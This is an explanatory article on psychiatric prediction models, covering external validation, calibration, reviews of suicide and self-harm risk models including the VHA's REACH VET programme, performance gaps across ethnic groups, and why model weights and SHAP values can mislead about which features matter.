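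Models predicting change did much worse in the study by Coutts and colleagues. The correlations for percentage change were at most 0.23, and models predicting a 25% reduction failed external validation. Coutts and colleagues accept that persistence of symptoms explains some, but not all, of their models' success. When they divided the established patients into quarters by initial severity, the remission model still had a balanced accuracy of 60–62% in the middle two quarters, but only 50–57% in the mildest and most severe quarters.

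The models' probabilities travelled less well than their classifications. Coutts and colleagues measured calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. They sorted patients into ten bins by predicted probability and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) × |observed share in bin k − average prediction in bin k|

Here *n_k* is the number of people in bin *k*, and *n* is the total. Coutts and colleagues regard an error of 0.1 or less as good. The model trained on established patients had an error of 0.16 in its own group and 0.23 in first-episode patients. It was too pessimistic for first-episode patients, which is unsurprising because 68% of them reached remission, compared with 31% of the established patients. A clinic could correct much of this error by adjusting the model to its own remission rate, but it would need outcomes from its own patients.

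Each model was also more accurate for some patients than for others. In its own group, the first-episode model had a balanced accuracy of 75% for people taking haloperidol and 53.5% for people taking quetiapine. The model for established illness did better for men (71%) than for women (63%), perhaps because 71% of that group were men.

Models of psychosis risk have come closest to routine use. Meehan and colleagues found two whose developers had estimated whether using them would improve on current practice. Clinics had tried a risk calculator based on one of these, and two studies gave preliminary evidence that it was technically feasible and that clinicians would use it. Meehan and colleagues also say that several extensively validated psychiatric models are about as accurate as established calculators for heart disease and cancer. Blind models can therefore pass external validation, at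 least when the outcome is predictable and the measurements are easy to repeat.

A model may be useful even if it doesn't work everywhere. Chekroud and colleagues suggest building one inside a large health service and testing it on that service's later patients. This wouldn't show whether the model fails elsewhere, but it matches how the service would use the model, and repeating the test would show whether accuracy declines over time. Chekroud has a commercial interest in this approach as co-founder of Spring Health, a company that matches patients with treatments.

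### How often researchers check

Most published models are never tested externally. Meehan and colleagues reviewed 308 psychiatric models published up to September 2020, excluding those based mainly on biological measurements. Researchers had externally validated 62 (20%). For 49 models, the AUC or an equivalent measure was available for both the original sample and new people. It was lower in new people for 38 models and the same or higher for 11, but only four of those 11 had more than 100 people with the outcome in the new sample.

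An earlier review, *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, gives a lower figure because it started from a broader set of studies. Of 584 modelling studies, 27 (4.6%) included external validation, and only one included a model that anyone had considered for clinical use.

Meehan and colleagues also found many of the mistakes that make a model likely to fail on patients elsewhere. The median number of events per variable was about 4. Only 19 of 220 development studies had chosen their predictors in advance from existing evidence or clinical knowledge, and most of the others used the data to select them. Researchers had checked calibration for 22% of the models.

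Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, reviewed only models that had been tested externally. Their search up to November 2021 found 28 studies of treatment for mood, anxiety or psychotic disorders. Combining the results for 28 models gave an average score of 0.72, mostly from AUCs. This is probably somewhat high, because they took the best model for each outcome when a study reported several.

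A hospital considering one of these models should care more about the prediction interval, which estimates the range of scores to expect in a new setting. Burghoorn and colleagues put it at 0.46 to 0.89, from useless to excellent. They calculated it after converting each score *c* to ln[c/(1 − c)]:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, *t* is about 2, and τ² is the variance between settings, estimated at 0.28. More studies would shrink SE but not τ². Even if researchers knew the average exactly, the interval would still run from about 0.48 to 0.88. A hospital therefore can't infer from a good average that a model will work for its own patients.

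Models for depression did worse than models for other disorders, but the type of disorder explained only about 3% of the variation in performance, and the number of predictors explained none. Two studies that predicted social outcomes, such as whether people would be in work or education, had some of the best scores. Burghoorn and colleagues judged only two of the 28 studies to be both at low risk of bias and applicable to ordinary care. Both took place close to routine practice and used logistic regression on information that clinics can easily get.

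### What the checklists ask for

Two recent guidelines are meant to make such problems visible. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. One item covers differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. A reader who knows these differences can tell a demanding external test from an easy one. But TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper can include every item even if the study itself is bad.

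*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for judging the study itself. It assesses a model's development separately from its evaluation, so a sound external test can still be rated as sound even if the model was badly built. Both parts cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The analysis questions cover sample size, validation, missing data, leakage and overfitting, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool.

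According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, another recent review, a high risk of bias in one area makes the overall risk high. Reviewers applied the same rule with the original PROBAST, which helps explain why Meehan and colleagues rated the development of 94.5% of models as at high risk of bias. A model with that rating may be less accurate than reported, but it isn't necessarily useless.

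Even an accurate model that passes external validation can harm patients. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not recover with psychotherapy, so a clinic with a long waiting list gives the place to someone else. The first patient goes untreated and stays ill. When researchers later check the model against the clinic's records, they count the prediction as correct, although therapy might have worked. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) argue in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that researchers should therefore evaluate how a model changes treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. Meehan and colleagues found almost no published studies that had done this in routine psychiatric care.

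## Rare outcomes: why an accurate suicide model can still be wrong about most people it flags

The retracted brain-scan study of suicidal thoughts had 34 participants. Models that predict suicide from health records often use data from hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and the label can come from a death certificate, which is less open to dispute than a diagnosis of depression. Some of these models have passed external validation. But suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, however large the dataset.

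### From likelihood ratio to predictive value

When a model flags someone, a clinician wants to know how likely that person is to have the outcome. This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity, and also on the prevalence *p*, the share of people who have the outcome in the period:

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

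The top line is the share of all people whom the model flags correctly, and the second term in the bottom line is the share who are false alarms. Dividing everything by (1 − specificity) gives a shorter form:

PPV = LR × p / (LR × p + 1 − p)

LR is the positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity/(1 − specificity). It measures how many times more likely the model is to flag a person who will have the outcome than a person who won't.

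Suppose a model flags 50% of the people who will have the outcome and 5% of those who won't, so the ratio is 10. The table shows the model's expected results for 100,000 people in each of three situations, based on one-year prevalences from the research literature.

| Population and outcome | Prevalence | Correctly flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
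| Discharged after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| Discharged after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 8,000 | 4,200 | 66% |

The AUC does not reflect this difference. It depends only on sensitivity and the false alarm rate, each a proportion within one group, so the relative size of the groups has no effect. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this model has an AUC of 0.88 in all three rows.

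*External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian Based Suicide Risk Model* (2023) reports that a model of suicide attempts trained on civilians had an AUC of 0.77 among US Navy personnel. The area under its precision–recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity, was only 0.004. This area is roughly the average PPV across cut-offs, so the model was wrong about nearly everyone it flagged. Retraining on Navy data raised the two figures to 0.92 and 0.66, but they were 0.75 and 0.003 in a test on data from a different period.

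### Fifty-three studies of suicide and self-harm

The prevalences in the table come from *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which gives the same three predictive values for a ratio of 10. The review covered 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The table shows its pooled results. In a cohort study, researchers follow a whole group of people, while in a case-control study they choose how many people with and without the outcome to include.

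| Outcome and design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Either, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

Spittal and colleagues used the average prevalence in the cohort studies for the last column, 0.7% for suicide and 2.1% for self-harm. PPVs taken directly from case-control studies can be far too high. For example, one such study reported a PPV of 90%, but 47% of its 600 children had the outcome. With the same likelihood ratio and a prevalence of 2.1%, the PPV would be 18%.

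A specificity of 95% is weak evidence that a model predicts suicide well. When a study reported several cut-offs, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the 5% of people with the highest predicted risk. If the outcome is rare, any model that flags 5% of people has a specificity of about 95%, even if it flags them at random. Sensitivity is more informative. Random flagging would find 5% of cases, so a sensitivity of 45% is much better than chance, but it still leaves more than half of the people who die by suicide in the "low-risk" group.

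Spittal and colleagues also describe the models as good at identifying who will not harm themselves, but that is easy when nearly everybody belongs to this group. The negative predictive values they report for self-harm, 96% in cohort studies and 90% in case-control studies, must also be wrong. At a prevalence of 2.1%, calling everyone low-risk would be right 97.9% of the time, and the pooled likelihood ratios imply negative predictive values of about 99%.

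They conclude that the models are no more accurate than older risk scales, which clinicians fill in by hand. Many guidelines already advise against using these scales to decide who gets treatment. The conclusion relies on earlier studies of the scales, not on a test of scales and models in the same patients, so either could be modestly more accurate.

The quality of the evidence was poor. Spittal and colleagues rated three studies at low risk of bias, 26 at high risk and 24 as unclear, and excluded another 48 that did not report enough data. When a study reported several models or follow-up periods, they used the best model and the longest follow-up. Both choices favour the models, because a longer follow-up raises the prevalence and therefore the PPV. Among patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, the prevalence of self-harm is 6.5% over a year but only 2.1% over the first four weeks, when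 a warning would be most useful. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, the PPV falls from 58% over the year to 30% over those four weeks.

### A more favourable review

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) were much more positive in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They reviewed 167 models, including ordinary regression models, and 29 external validations. The median C index, which equals the AUC for a yes–no outcome, was 0.82 in the original studies and 0.81 in the external validations. They point out that models in other areas of medicine, such as heart disease, perform similarly.

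The review identifies five models with good discrimination and calibration in new patients. One is OxMIS, which predicts suicide within a year in people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Simon and colleagues, predict suicide attempts or deaths within 90 days of a mental health or general medical visit. Two of the review's authors helped develop OxMIS and co-authored both of its external validations, which were the only ones in the review rated at low risk of bias.

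The Simon models were least well calibrated at the highest predicted risks. Among the 0.5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, the models for suicide death overestimated the risk two- to fourfold. A programme that contacts only the patients at highest risk would rely on these predictions.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues were at least as critical of the field as Spittal and colleagues were. Researchers had externally validated only 14 of the 167 models, and every model's development was at high risk of bias. Clinicians could not use some of the models, because researchers had defined the moment of prediction by counting back from a suicide attempt, which is impossible before an attempt has happened.

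For a quarter of the models, researchers had artificially balanced the groups with and without the outcome before training, and they had corrected the resulting probabilities for only one of these models. If an outcome affects one person in 125 and training gives both groups equal weight, the model will assign a person of average risk a probability of about 50% instead of 0.8%.

The two reviews disagree mainly because they judge models by different standards. Spittal and colleagues ask whether a yes–no flag is accurate enough to decide who gets treatment, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues ask whether a model ranks people well and gives them realistic probabilities. If a model gives 1,000 people a risk of 0.3% and three of them die, its calibration is perfect, but flagging all of them would give a PPV of only 0.3%. Spittal and colleagues also average across the literature, whereas Seyedsalehi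 and colleagues pick out the best-validated models.

Both reviews include one of the five recommended models, the Simon model for suicide after a mental health visit. Spittal and colleagues' table lists its sensitivity as 48%, its likelihood ratio as 11 and its PPV as 0.3%. The reviews agree fairly well on how accurate this model is but disagree on how useful that accuracy is.

### When a low predictive value is enough

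Whether such a model is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose it flags 10,000 people with a PPV of 0.3%, so 30 of them will die by suicide, and a phone call would prevent one in ten of these deaths. (The costs and benefits in this example are invented.) Calling everyone would save three lives. At $30 a call, that is $100,000 per life saved, and the other 9,970 people would lose a few minutes each. If the clinic instead admitted all 10,000 to hospital at $10,000 each, and this prevented the same number of deaths, it would cost over $33 million per life saved. Thousands of people would also spend time on a ward for no benefit.

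Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation study that supports this argument. It found that, at a specificity of 95%, follow-up contact could be cost-effective if the model's sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it was at least 36%. The pooled sensitivities in cohort studies exceed both thresholds. Spittal and colleagues reply that a high cut-off would still deny help to most of the people who need it, and that hospitals should offer a proper assessment and effective aftercare to everyone who has harmed themselves.

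That reply is convincing for a hospital treating self-harm, where the group is fairly small and the risk is high. It is less convincing for a health service with millions of patients, which can't offer them all intensive follow-up. The service has to choose who receives it, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that this choice currently relies on clinicians' subjective judgement.

### The record of REACH VET

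The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) has used a suicide model since 2017. Its programme, REACH VET, uses a logistic regression with 61 variables to estimate every patient's risk each month and flags the top 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator tells each flagged patient's clinicians, who review the treatment, contact the patient and may offer extra care, such as a safety plan for use in a crisis.

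*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction model* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. The table shows the monthly averages over the following 30 days.

| | All patients | Flagged patients | PPV | Share of cases not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 6,277,109 | 6,276 | | |
| Suicides | 179 | 3.4 | 0.054% | 98.1% |
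| Suicides or attempts | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

The likelihood ratio for suicide was about 19, twice the average in Spittal and colleagues' review. The PPV was still tiny because only about three patients in 100,000 died by suicide each month. Even if the flagged group had included all 179 patients who died by suicide, its PPV would have been only 2.9%. Sensitivity was low partly because the model flagged so few people.

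The programme was running at the time, so it may have prevented some suicides, making correct warnings look like false alarms. Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal, because evaluations had found no reduction in deaths.

The model does identify people whom clinicians might overlook. According to 2017 slides from the Veterans Health Administration, only 30% of patients in the model's top 0.1% for risk had been identified as high-risk from clinical signs. Questionnaires also miss many people at risk. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts.

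*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the programme helped by comparing 173,313 patients from before and after it began. Simply comparing patients before and after they entered the top tier would mislead, because they tend to enter it after an unusually bad few months and many would improve without the programme. The researchers therefore calculated how much more the top 0.1% improved than patients just below the cut-off, then subtracted the corresponding difference for the years before the programme.

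The share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points in the flagged group and by 4 points in the group just below. Before the programme, the equivalent falls were 7 and 3 points. The estimated effect is therefore (10 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raises it to 5 points, the figure usually quoted. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because such a limited adjustment changed the estimate surprisingly much. Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan.

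The REACH VET programme had no detectable effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and estimated that the suicide rate was 0.92 times what it would have been without the programme. The 95% interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so the result is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction in suicides among flagged patients to a 24% increase. They calculated that detecting a 10% reduction over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

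REACH VET is decent evidence that a model with a very low PPV can direct useful care to people who need it. But at this cut-off, it can't reduce the total number of suicides much. Preventing every suicide among flagged patients in the month after the calculation would have saved three or four people out of 179.

### Complex models against logistic regression

With prevalence fixed, the PPV can rise only if the likelihood ratio does. More complicated algorithms have so far helped little. *Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers after leaving active service* (2024) found that, in 800,579 former soldiers, a lasso model discriminated as well as ensembles of machine learning models except over the shortest periods. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* based the conclusion in its title on data from more than 25 million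 visits.

Using more predictors or more complex models was not clearly linked to better suicide prediction. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a median C index of 0.82 both for models with at least one case per candidate predictor and for models with less than one. In *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans*, ensembles of nonlinear models had a C index of 0.73 for suicide within two years, slightly below the median of 0.76 for externally validated suicide models. The REACH VET team had cut an earlier model from 381 variables to 61 and kept a similar concentration of suicides in the highest-risk tier.

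The VHA's new model, REACH VET 2.0, may be an exception. In use since June 2025, it combines several algorithms and uses 650 predictors from more than 7 million veterans. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk*, reports that it identifies more cases than the old model. But the data and predictors changed along with the algorithm, so the improvement doesn't show that complexity was responsible.

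On present evidence, penalised regression performs about as well as any other method for this task. One likely reason is that a flexible model needs many examples of the rarer outcome, and these datasets contain few. Only 2,084 of the 800,579 former soldiers died by suicide. Another likely reason is that health records seldom include the events that come just before a suicide, such as an eviction or the end of a relationship.

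### What a health record measures

Health records describe contact with services as well as illness. Suppose two people are equally depressed, but one has seen a psychiatrist several times and the other has never asked for help. The first has a diagnosis, prescriptions and perhaps a recorded suicide attempt, all of which raise the predicted risk. The second person's record looks like a healthy person's, so their predicted risk is low. A model trained on millions of such records learns this pattern more precisely, and external validation in another health service with the same gaps won't reveal the error.

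The outcome labels can also be wrong. According to McCarthy, VHA facilities report only about one in three suicides among their patients, which is why the researchers use death certificates. No equivalent register exists for suicide attempts. Someone who survives an attempt and never goes to hospital is a non-case in the data, so a model that flagged them appears to have made a mistake.

These gaps probably differ between groups. Yates Coley, a biostatistician at Kaiser Permanente, told The Hospitalist that models based on health records may perpetuate inequities "by presuming that past healthcare patterns accurately reflect actual needs". If a group has less access to psychiatric care, its members will have fewer recorded diagnoses than other people at the same level of risk.

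### Accuracy in different ethnic groups

In *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested how well models predicted suicide after mental health visits in each racial and ethnic group. They concluded that the models could have fewer benefits and more potential harms for Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients whose ethnicity was not recorded than for White, Hispanic and Asian patients. An AUC for the whole population would not show this, because it mostly reflects the largest group.

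The way models are fitted is part of the explanation, along with unequal access to care. Coley told the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021) that current methods maximise performance across the whole population, so accuracy for White patients takes precedence. The algorithm minimises an average loss, so a group that supplies 1% of the data has little influence on the average even if the model fails for everyone in it.

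The failure is also hard to measure in small groups. According to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, only 37,717 of the 3.4 million visits used to validate one primary care model were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. About 0.014% of general medical visits are followed by a suicide within 90 days, which would be about five of those 37,717 visits. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, sensitivity for Black patients was sometimes zero, but one test set contained only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so sensitivity in that set could only be 0% or 100%.

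The disparity is not inevitable. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients With Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Who Received Opioids* describes a random forest with similar error rates for Black and White patients. Recalibration can also help. One of the Simon models underestimated the American Indian patients' risk of a suicide attempt, and adjusting its probabilities to local data reduced the error.

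Choosing predictors by their overall power can disadvantage other minorities too. The Fuller Project's investigation *Artificial Intelligence* found that the original REACH VET model favoured white men and left out military sexual trauma, which affects a far greater percentage of women than men. A VHA official explained that this trauma was not among the most powerful predictors. But only about 7% of the patients in McCarthy and colleagues' evaluation were women, so a variable could greatly improve predictions for women and still add little to overall accuracy.

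REACH VET 2.0 includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Removing race doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because diagnoses and service use can mean different things in different groups. ORNL reports that the new model performs equitably across demographic groups, but even among 7 million veterans, there may be too few suicides in the smallest groups to be sure.

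## What the fitted weights can and cannot explain

A model fitted to health records can identify which people tend to have an outcome, but its weights don't show what would happen if somebody changed one of the features. For example, a model that predicts suicide might give a large positive weight to a recent antidepressant prescription. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people who are already ill, so the prescription can predict suicide even if the drug protects the people who take it. Stopping the drug would then lower the predicted risk but might raise the actual risk.

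A feature can get a large weight without having any relationship with the disorder, causal or statistical. Good accuracy therefore doesn't justify reading the weights as a list of affected brain regions or risk factors.

### A large weight on an irrelevant feature

Suppose that one brain connection, x₁, reflects both depression and head movement in the scanner, and that another, x₂, reflects only the movement:

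x₁ = s + m

x₂ = m

Here *s* is 1 for patients and −1 for controls, and *m* is movement, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Movement has the same distribution in both groups, so it is not a confounder. If the groups are the same size, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 69% of the time, and one that uses only x₂ is right 50% of the time. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 is always right.

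The two weights are equally large, although the second connection has nothing to do with depression. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use a similar example to show that a misleading weight is not a sign of a badly fitted model, since even the best possible model needs it.

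In another of their examples, two groups differ only on the first of two features, yet the best linear classifier gives the second feature twice the weight of the first. This is partly because the second feature varies much less. If a team standardised both features, the second weight would be about 43% of the first. With two standardised features, a suppressor always has the smaller weight. But in a model with hundreds of features, a suppressor that removes noise from a strong feature can easily get more weight than weaker features that are related to the disorder.

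Suppressors can be ordinary variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a model needs a person's age as an input to detect whether their reading is unusual. Head size could similarly be needed to detect an unusual hippocampal volume in a brain scan.

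### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights of a linear model into a pattern, which measures how strongly each feature varies with the model's output. For a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to

Σw = Cov(x, output)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and *w* is the list of weights. In the example, the variance of *s* is 1 and the variance of *m* is 4, so the first connection has a variance of 5, the second has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The pattern is

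- first connection: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
- second connection: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The second connection now correctly gets zero.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, in which a strong distracting signal partly overlapped with the signal of interest. The weights of a logistic regression without a penalty had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. A lasso penalty raised this to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76, but the weights were still not safe to interpret. The converted patterns all had correlations of at least 0.96.

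Each sensor's covariance with the label, calculated separately, did as well as the converted patterns. The two methods are equivalent for ordinary least squares regression. A pattern may therefore show little more than a simple comparison of patients and controls on each feature.

One-at-a-time measures also miss features that matter only in combination, as Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley*. Suppose that half of people have gene variant A, half independently have variant B, and a disorder affects those who have exactly one of the two. Neither variant predicts the disorder alone, but together they predict it perfectly. (Martin and Haufe's own example multiplies two variables that are each 0 or 1. As printed it doesn't work, because each variable does predict the product, but it would work with values of −1 and 1.)

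A pattern also depends on how well the model has isolated the signal. If the output is mostly noise, features that carry the noise will appear in the pattern, so Haufe and colleagues suggest using the model's accuracy to help judge whether a pattern is worth interpreting. The conversion cannot separate processes that occur together, so if most patients take a drug that affects the brain, the pattern will include the drug's effects.

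### Equally good models with different weights

Weights can also fail to replicate when every feature is genuinely related to the disorder. Suppose the thicknesses of two neighbouring brain regions have a correlation of 0.95, and each has a correlation of 0.30 with the diagnosis. The predictions of a model that uses either region alone have a correlation of 0.300 with the diagnosis, and those of a model that weights both equally have a correlation of 0.304. A team would need a test set of about 12,000 people to detect this difference reliably.

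The best standardised weight for each of the two regions is 0.15. If a team estimates these weights from 1,000 people by ordinary regression, the sum of the weights has a standard error of 0.03, but the difference between them has a standard error of 0.19. One sample could easily give weights of 0.25 and 0.06, and the next 0.06 and 0.25. The predictions would hardly change, but researchers would conclude from each sample that a different region was more important.

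Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The effect also occurs in genetics. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity differ in which genes are important.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no method of ranking correlated features can have all of these properties:

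- It is faithful, so the ranking reflects what the model does.
- It is stable, so retraining the model does not change the ranking.
- It is complete, so every feature ranks above or below every other.

If features A and B are interchangeable, training can produce one good model that relies more on A and another that relies more on B. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore changes from one model to the other. The only stable alternative is to rank A and B as tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They propose averaging importance scores across at least 25 models and accepting ties.

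More data can help too. In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) used brain connectivity to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health in 5,260 children. They fitted models separately to two halves of the sample, about 2,600 children each, and compared the results. The average agreement between Haufe patterns was 0.75 for cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health, where 1 is perfect agreement. The original weights were unreliable even in samples of this size, which are far larger than those in most psychiatric imaging studies.

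Chen and colleagues found more reliable patterns for outcomes that were easier to predict. But for a given type of outcome, algorithms that predicted better did not clearly give more reliable patterns. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) compared many methods on public datasets. They likewise found no association between accuracy and stability, and interpretations were notably less stable than predictions. Choosing the most accurate algorithm therefore does not guarantee a trustworthy list of features.

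### The weights of a depression classifier near chance

Belov and colleagues examined the weights of a linear SVM trained on all 5,365 people in their study of depression. After they used ComBat to remove site effects, balanced accuracy was close to chance, yet most of the cortical features with large weights were the same as before. Many of these features were in regions that earlier research had linked to depression.

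The SVM could have found the brain regions involved in depression even if the signal was too weak for diagnosis. A small average difference can be real and still be nearly useless for classifying individuals. *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) offers some support for this reading. It found that too few people distort a ranking of features more than too few features do, so a model with poor accuracy might still rank its features sensibly if its sample is large.

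However, the overlap before and after ComBat is weak evidence, because both models used the same people and the same diagnoses. ComBat largely preserves the differences between people within each site, so if patients at some sites happened to have a thinner cortex in one region, that chance difference would influence both sets of weights. Some of the same cohorts had also contributed to the earlier research, so its agreement with the weights is not independent evidence. When Belov and colleagues trained models on single sites, the weights did not correspond strongly between sites, although many of those samples were small. They advise caution in interpreting the regions.

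The signs of the weights can also mislead. Belov and colleagues report that four regions were thicker in patients, which earlier studies had not found. They seem to have inferred this from the weights, but these regions could be suppressors. People with a thick cortex in one region tend to have a thick cortex elsewhere, so a model can detect local thinning better if it compares an affected region with an unaffected one. The unaffected region then gets a positive weight, as if it were thicker in patients. Comparing the average thickness in patients and controls would show whether it is.

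A small weight can also mislead, because a region can differ between the groups and still add little to a model that already has other features. No subcortical volume, including that of the hippocampus, kept a large weight after ComBat, although the large pooled study that Steele and Paulus cited had found a smaller hippocampus in depression.

### What a SHAP value measures

Many researchers now explain their models with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a model's output for one person among the features. It uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players:

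φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that excludes *j*, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. Suppose the features are revealed one at a time. The formula averages, over every possible order, how much the expected output changes when feature *j* is revealed. The values for all the features add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output.

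Take a patient from the movement example with *s* = 1 and *m* = 3. The first connection is 4, the second is 3, and the output is 4 − 3 = 1. SHAP has two common versions, which differ in how they fill in the unknown features:

| Version | First connection | Second connection |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores correlations between features | 4 | −3 |
| Uses correlations between features | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The −3 correctly describes the model, which did subtract 3. But a healthy person who moved by the same amount would also get −3 for the second connection, so the value doesn't indicate whether someone is depressed.

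*Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* recommends conditional SHAP, the version that uses correlations, because variables such as sleep quality and stress are related. In the movement example, conditional SHAP greatly reduces the suppressor's share but does not remove it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both versions of SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors, along with LIME and permutation importance (the drop in accuracy when a feature is shuffled). Keeping only the top-ranked features typically doesn't solve the problem, according to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023).

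Martin and Haufe show how badly a reader could go wrong. In their example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

A blood glucose reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but is normal for a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. The more the patient ate, the less likely a given reading is due to diabetes. Carbohydrate therefore gets negative Shapley values when intake is high, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's modified method gives carbohydrate no importance, but it requires researchers to specify what causes what, and a blind model is built without that knowledge.

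Stability doesn't solve this problem. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP gave more stable rankings than the other attribution methods it compared. But a suppressor that always has the same effect in the model will be rated as important every time, so a perfectly repeatable explanation can still mislead. Chen and colleagues prove that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate measure of importance.

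*An interpretable XAI deep EEG model for schizophrenia diagnosis using feature selection* describes SHAP as a way to attribute a model's predictions to particular brain regions or biomarkers. SHAP can indicate which inputs influenced a prediction, but that doesn't make those inputs markers of schizophrenia.

### Weights as leads

Weights and attributions can still help researchers find mistakes. Burdisso and colleagues, for example, looked at which words their depression classifier relied on, and this pointed them to the interviewer's follow-up questions. Their evidence that the classifier was using these questions came from experiments with parts of the interview.

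A large weight on a suspected confounder such as head movement can mean either that the classifier is using movement to predict the diagnosis or that it is correctly subtracting movement from the other features. The covariance between movement and the model's output helps to distinguish the two. It is zero in the suppressor example because the classifier has removed movement completely. A clear association would be a reason to run a formal test such as Spisak's.

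Weights can also suggest hypotheses about a disorder. A model may pick up a combination of genes or symptoms that nobody had thought to examine, and researchers can then look for it in new people. To learn whether a feature causes the disorder, they would usually need an experiment that changes the feature, or strong assumptions about how the data arose.

### Whether a validated tool needs an explanation

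Hauser and colleagues argue that interpretability is crucial for psychiatric models to reach the clinic. Chen and colleagues add that users need to trust a model and that European data protection law gives patients a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

The opposing view is that a tool needs to work, and that testing it on new patients shows whether it does. Haufe and colleagues accept this for brain–computer interfaces, which allow paralysed people to communicate. Such a device has to decode brain activity accurately, but there is no reason to expect its weights to show where the activity comes from. A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know where the activity comes from, and could cut in the wrong place by following a classifier's weights.

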